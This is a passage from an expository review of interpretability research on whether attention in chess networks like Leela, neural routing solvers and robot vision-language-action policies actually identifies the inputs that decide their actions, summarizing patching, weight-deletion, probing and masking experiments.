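Jenner and colleagues next patched the output of each attention head in turn. One head, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. It often put a large weight on the follow-up square when updating the vector for the current move's destination. This would move information about the checkmate on h4 into the vector for g6, where the action head can use it.

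In a test of this, setting that single weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% to about 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head together did much less damage. If the drop were merely the result of an unfamiliar internal state, zeroing 4,095 weights should have caused a larger one.

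Other heads have attention maps that resemble the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues inspected the maps and identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the follow-up was a rook move, for example, they cut the connections in the rook heads that carried information out of the follow-up square, except the one to the rook's starting square, to hide what the rook would do after arriving. In puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up, cutting these connections in the matching heads lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while cutting them in heads for other pieces had little effect.

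A probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal vectors, correctly predicted the destination of the follow-up move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. This shows only that the information is present. The evidence that the network uses it comes from the patching and weight-deletion experiments.

### How the choice of puzzles limits the result

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%. They kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

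- A much smaller network gave every correct move by the player a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the expected line of play was clear.

They also selected the altered positions, keeping only alterations that pushed Leela's probability for the original best move below 10% while hardly changing the small network's output. These filters favour cases in which a simple rule of thumb is not enough. They don't require the follow-up square to be important, so the contrast between 1.88 and 0.55 is still informative. But the size of the effect applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, not to ordinary positions or to its mistakes.

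The filters also raised the share of sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles, where zeroing the single weight in L12H12 did less damage than zeroing the rest of the head.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, separated the puzzles further. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the follow-up went to a different square, especially if the line led to checkmate. When the follow-up landed where the opponent had just moved, or when all three moves had different destinations, no single attention head had a strong effect. An attention map that explains the network's play on one kind of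 puzzle may therefore explain little about its play on another.

Cruz also examined positions with two roughly equal lines of play. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. So a move's score depended on the prospects of a competing move, much as the predator affected the choice between two foods in the earlier example.

Even for the same tactic, the attention layers that matter most can change. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines a different, eight-layer network. The experiment removes each attention head in turn and averages the heads' depths, weighting each head by how much its removal changes a move's score. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, this average depth increased as the skill level rose, although the network's parameters stayed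 fixed.

### When the solution is present but loses

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the same tests to puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They fed the vectors from intermediate layers to the action head and found that the correct move often ranked first partway through the network but no longer did by the end. They call puzzles with this pattern forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

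In unsolved puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as it did in solved ones. Patching the follow-up square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the follow-up move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one puzzle, the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

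The attention weight thus affected the correct move's score even though the network chose another move. The same effect can decide the choice in one case but not in another, as a simplified example with two moves shows. Suppose cutting the weight lowers a sacrifice's score by 1.8 and leaves a quiet alternative's score at 4.

| | Score of the sacrifice | Its probability | Its probability after the cut |
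|---|---|---|---|
| Solved puzzle | 5 | 73% | 31% |
| Forgotten puzzle | 3 | 27% | 6% |

In the solved puzzle, the cut changes the move the agent chooses. In the forgotten puzzle, the agent still chooses the quiet move after the cut, so an explanation of that choice has to account for what favoured the quiet move.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer. The final feed-forward layer, which processes each square's vector separately, then replaced it with another move. Attention maps could not have shown this change because the feed-forward layer does not use attention.

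Sandmann and colleagues attribute the reversal to a learned preference for safe play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. They then shifted the internal vectors at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new errors.

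This is causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes, but the shift did more than restore forgotten solutions. With the shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive may help even when there is no hidden solution to restore.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training objective was not at fault. The network had probably learned a preference that suits ordinary games and applied it to unusual positions.

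*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in a newer Leela network. A queen move gave immediate checkmate, but the network assigned it a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers trained simpler layers to imitate the network's own, broke the calculation into separate features, and measured how removing each feature changed the moves' probabilities. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defence around one pawn. This is only one position, and the method depends on how well the simpler layers imitate the originals. Across many positions, the researchers also found that the information that mattered for a move gradually gathered on its starting and destination squares, as the design of the action head would require.

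### Tests on routing heads

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) studied two routing models with attention action heads, POMO and the model by Kool and colleagues. An earlier analysis, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025), had found directions in a routing encoder's vectors that corresponded to boundaries and clusters of cities, but had not tested whether those directions affected the model's choices.

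Both models studied by Askari and colleagues followed a surprisingly rigid pattern. POMO's tours moved clockwise around the starting city and those of Kool and colleagues' model moved anticlockwise, and both swung repeatedly between the edge of the map and its interior. When Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on maps with clustered cities, it made these swings within one cluster before moving to the next, so the training maps had shaped the pattern. A city may get the highest score because it comes next in a learned sweep, but its attention weight alone is not enough to identify this reason.

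They also ran removal tests on the vectors that represent the state, replacing the vector of the current or starting city with an average taken from many maps and measuring how far the probability of the original next choice fell. This removes the information specific to that city's vector but leaves any information about the city that the encoder has passed to other vectors. Deleting an unvisited city from the map and running the encoder again would test the inputs more directly.

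The clearest causal results came from LEHD, the model that computes new vectors at every step. Its immediate choice depended strongly on the current city, while the starting city affected the direction of the later route. Askari and colleagues also worked out the route that would follow from LEHD's second-choice city. They then altered the vectors of cities two to five steps ahead on that route to look more like those of cities the model was about to visit. This shifted the model's preference towards the second choice, even though the vectors of both leading candidates were unchanged. As with Leela, information about later steps helped determine the next one.

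### Attention in robot policies

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One such model, π0.5, plans 50 movements at a time, with one internal item, or token, for each. The robot carries out the first five movements, then replans. Researchers had previously noticed high attention on the first and last movement tokens and used it to decide how many movements to carry out before replanning.

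In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the two end tokens together received 5.4% of the attention given to all 50 tokens, compared with an equal share of 4%. The excess came from the signal that marks each token's position. When they removed this signal, the excess disappeared in most conditions. In the first layer, giving two middle tokens the end positions moved the extra attention to them.

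They then tested which tokens the robot needed, with 250 simulated household episodes for each condition:

| Change to the network | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Remove the first and last tokens from attention | +3.2 |
| Set their value vectors to zero | +2.8 |
| Give them value vectors from another scene | −3.2 to −7.2 |
| Give two early tokens value vectors from another scene | −25.2 to −28.4 |
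| Set the value vector of the input's start marker to zero | +6.0 and +13.2 in two runs |

The end tokens attracted extra attention but mattered much less than the early tokens. This may be partly because the robot carries out the movements for both early tokens but never the movement for the last one. The start marker received more attention than all the image tokens or all the instruction tokens in 12 of 18 layers, yet the robot did better without the marker's content. Replacing that content with the start marker's content from another scene made no difference, so the robot was getting no information about its current scene from it.

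Zheng and colleagues also replaced all the attention among the 50 tokens with a fixed pattern, taken from other tasks, that depended only on how far apart two tokens were. The robot succeeded in 64 of 150 episodes, compared with 58 with its normal attention. With equal weights it succeeded in only 6. The robot needed the general pattern but not the details that varied with the scene, so a map of these weights for one decision would do little to explain that decision. All these results come from one trained model, and repeating the same condition changed the outcome of 7 to 11% of episodes.

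Attention maps can also fail to show a change in a robot's behavior. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that alters a robot policy's internal vectors while the policy runs. The share of image attention on the task object stayed close to its usual level, so the maps did not reliably reveal the intervention.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked robots to pick up an object other than the one usually requested in that scene. All the policies mostly went for the usual object. The instruction changed the action predictions at intermediate layers, but attention from the word for the new object could stay on the usual one. This suggests that the connection between word and object fails in the attention. One could test this explanation by moving the attention to the new object and checking whether the robot goes for it.

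*EWAM* (2026) reports a test of this more direct kind, on a policy whose attention maps suggested that it used video mainly in its middle layers. Masking the video in those layers reduced performance to 0.25%, compared with 91.98% when it was masked in the first ten layers and 65.82% in the last ten. The network had not been trained with these masks, but their small effect in the early layers suggests that this alone did not cause the drop to 0.25%. The attention maps correctly indicated the layers where video as a whole mattered most, which is a broader claim than identifying the object that determined a movement.

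Researchers can test attention to individual objects by altering the image. *VLA-Trace* (2026) hides the target object, the robot's gripper, the rest of its body or the background to check whether the policy needs the regions that get high attention. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each region's influence from many such changes. The resulting scores explained the policies' actions more faithfully than existing methods did. The share of influence that came from irrelevant regions also helped predict how well a policy would cope with new conditions.

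### Where attention did identify the deciding input

The best case for internal attention is the single weight in L12H12, in puzzles that Leela solves and that begin with a sacrifice. It worked there because the follow-up square's vector held information about the follow-up move, the weight moved that information to a square that the action head reads, and the final layers did not override it. By contrast, the start marker in π0.5 held nothing specific to the scene, and in the forgotten puzzles the final layers did override the information.

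These results are unusually clear because Jenner and colleagues compared one weight with all the others in the same head, and *EWAM* compared the same mask at different depths.

Even in Leela, the attention maps alone were not enough to identify the deciding input. Jenner and colleagues found L12H12 by patching all 360 attention heads, and only then interpreted its weights. The weight on the follow-up square was the largest of that head's 4,096 weights in just 29.8% of puzzles.
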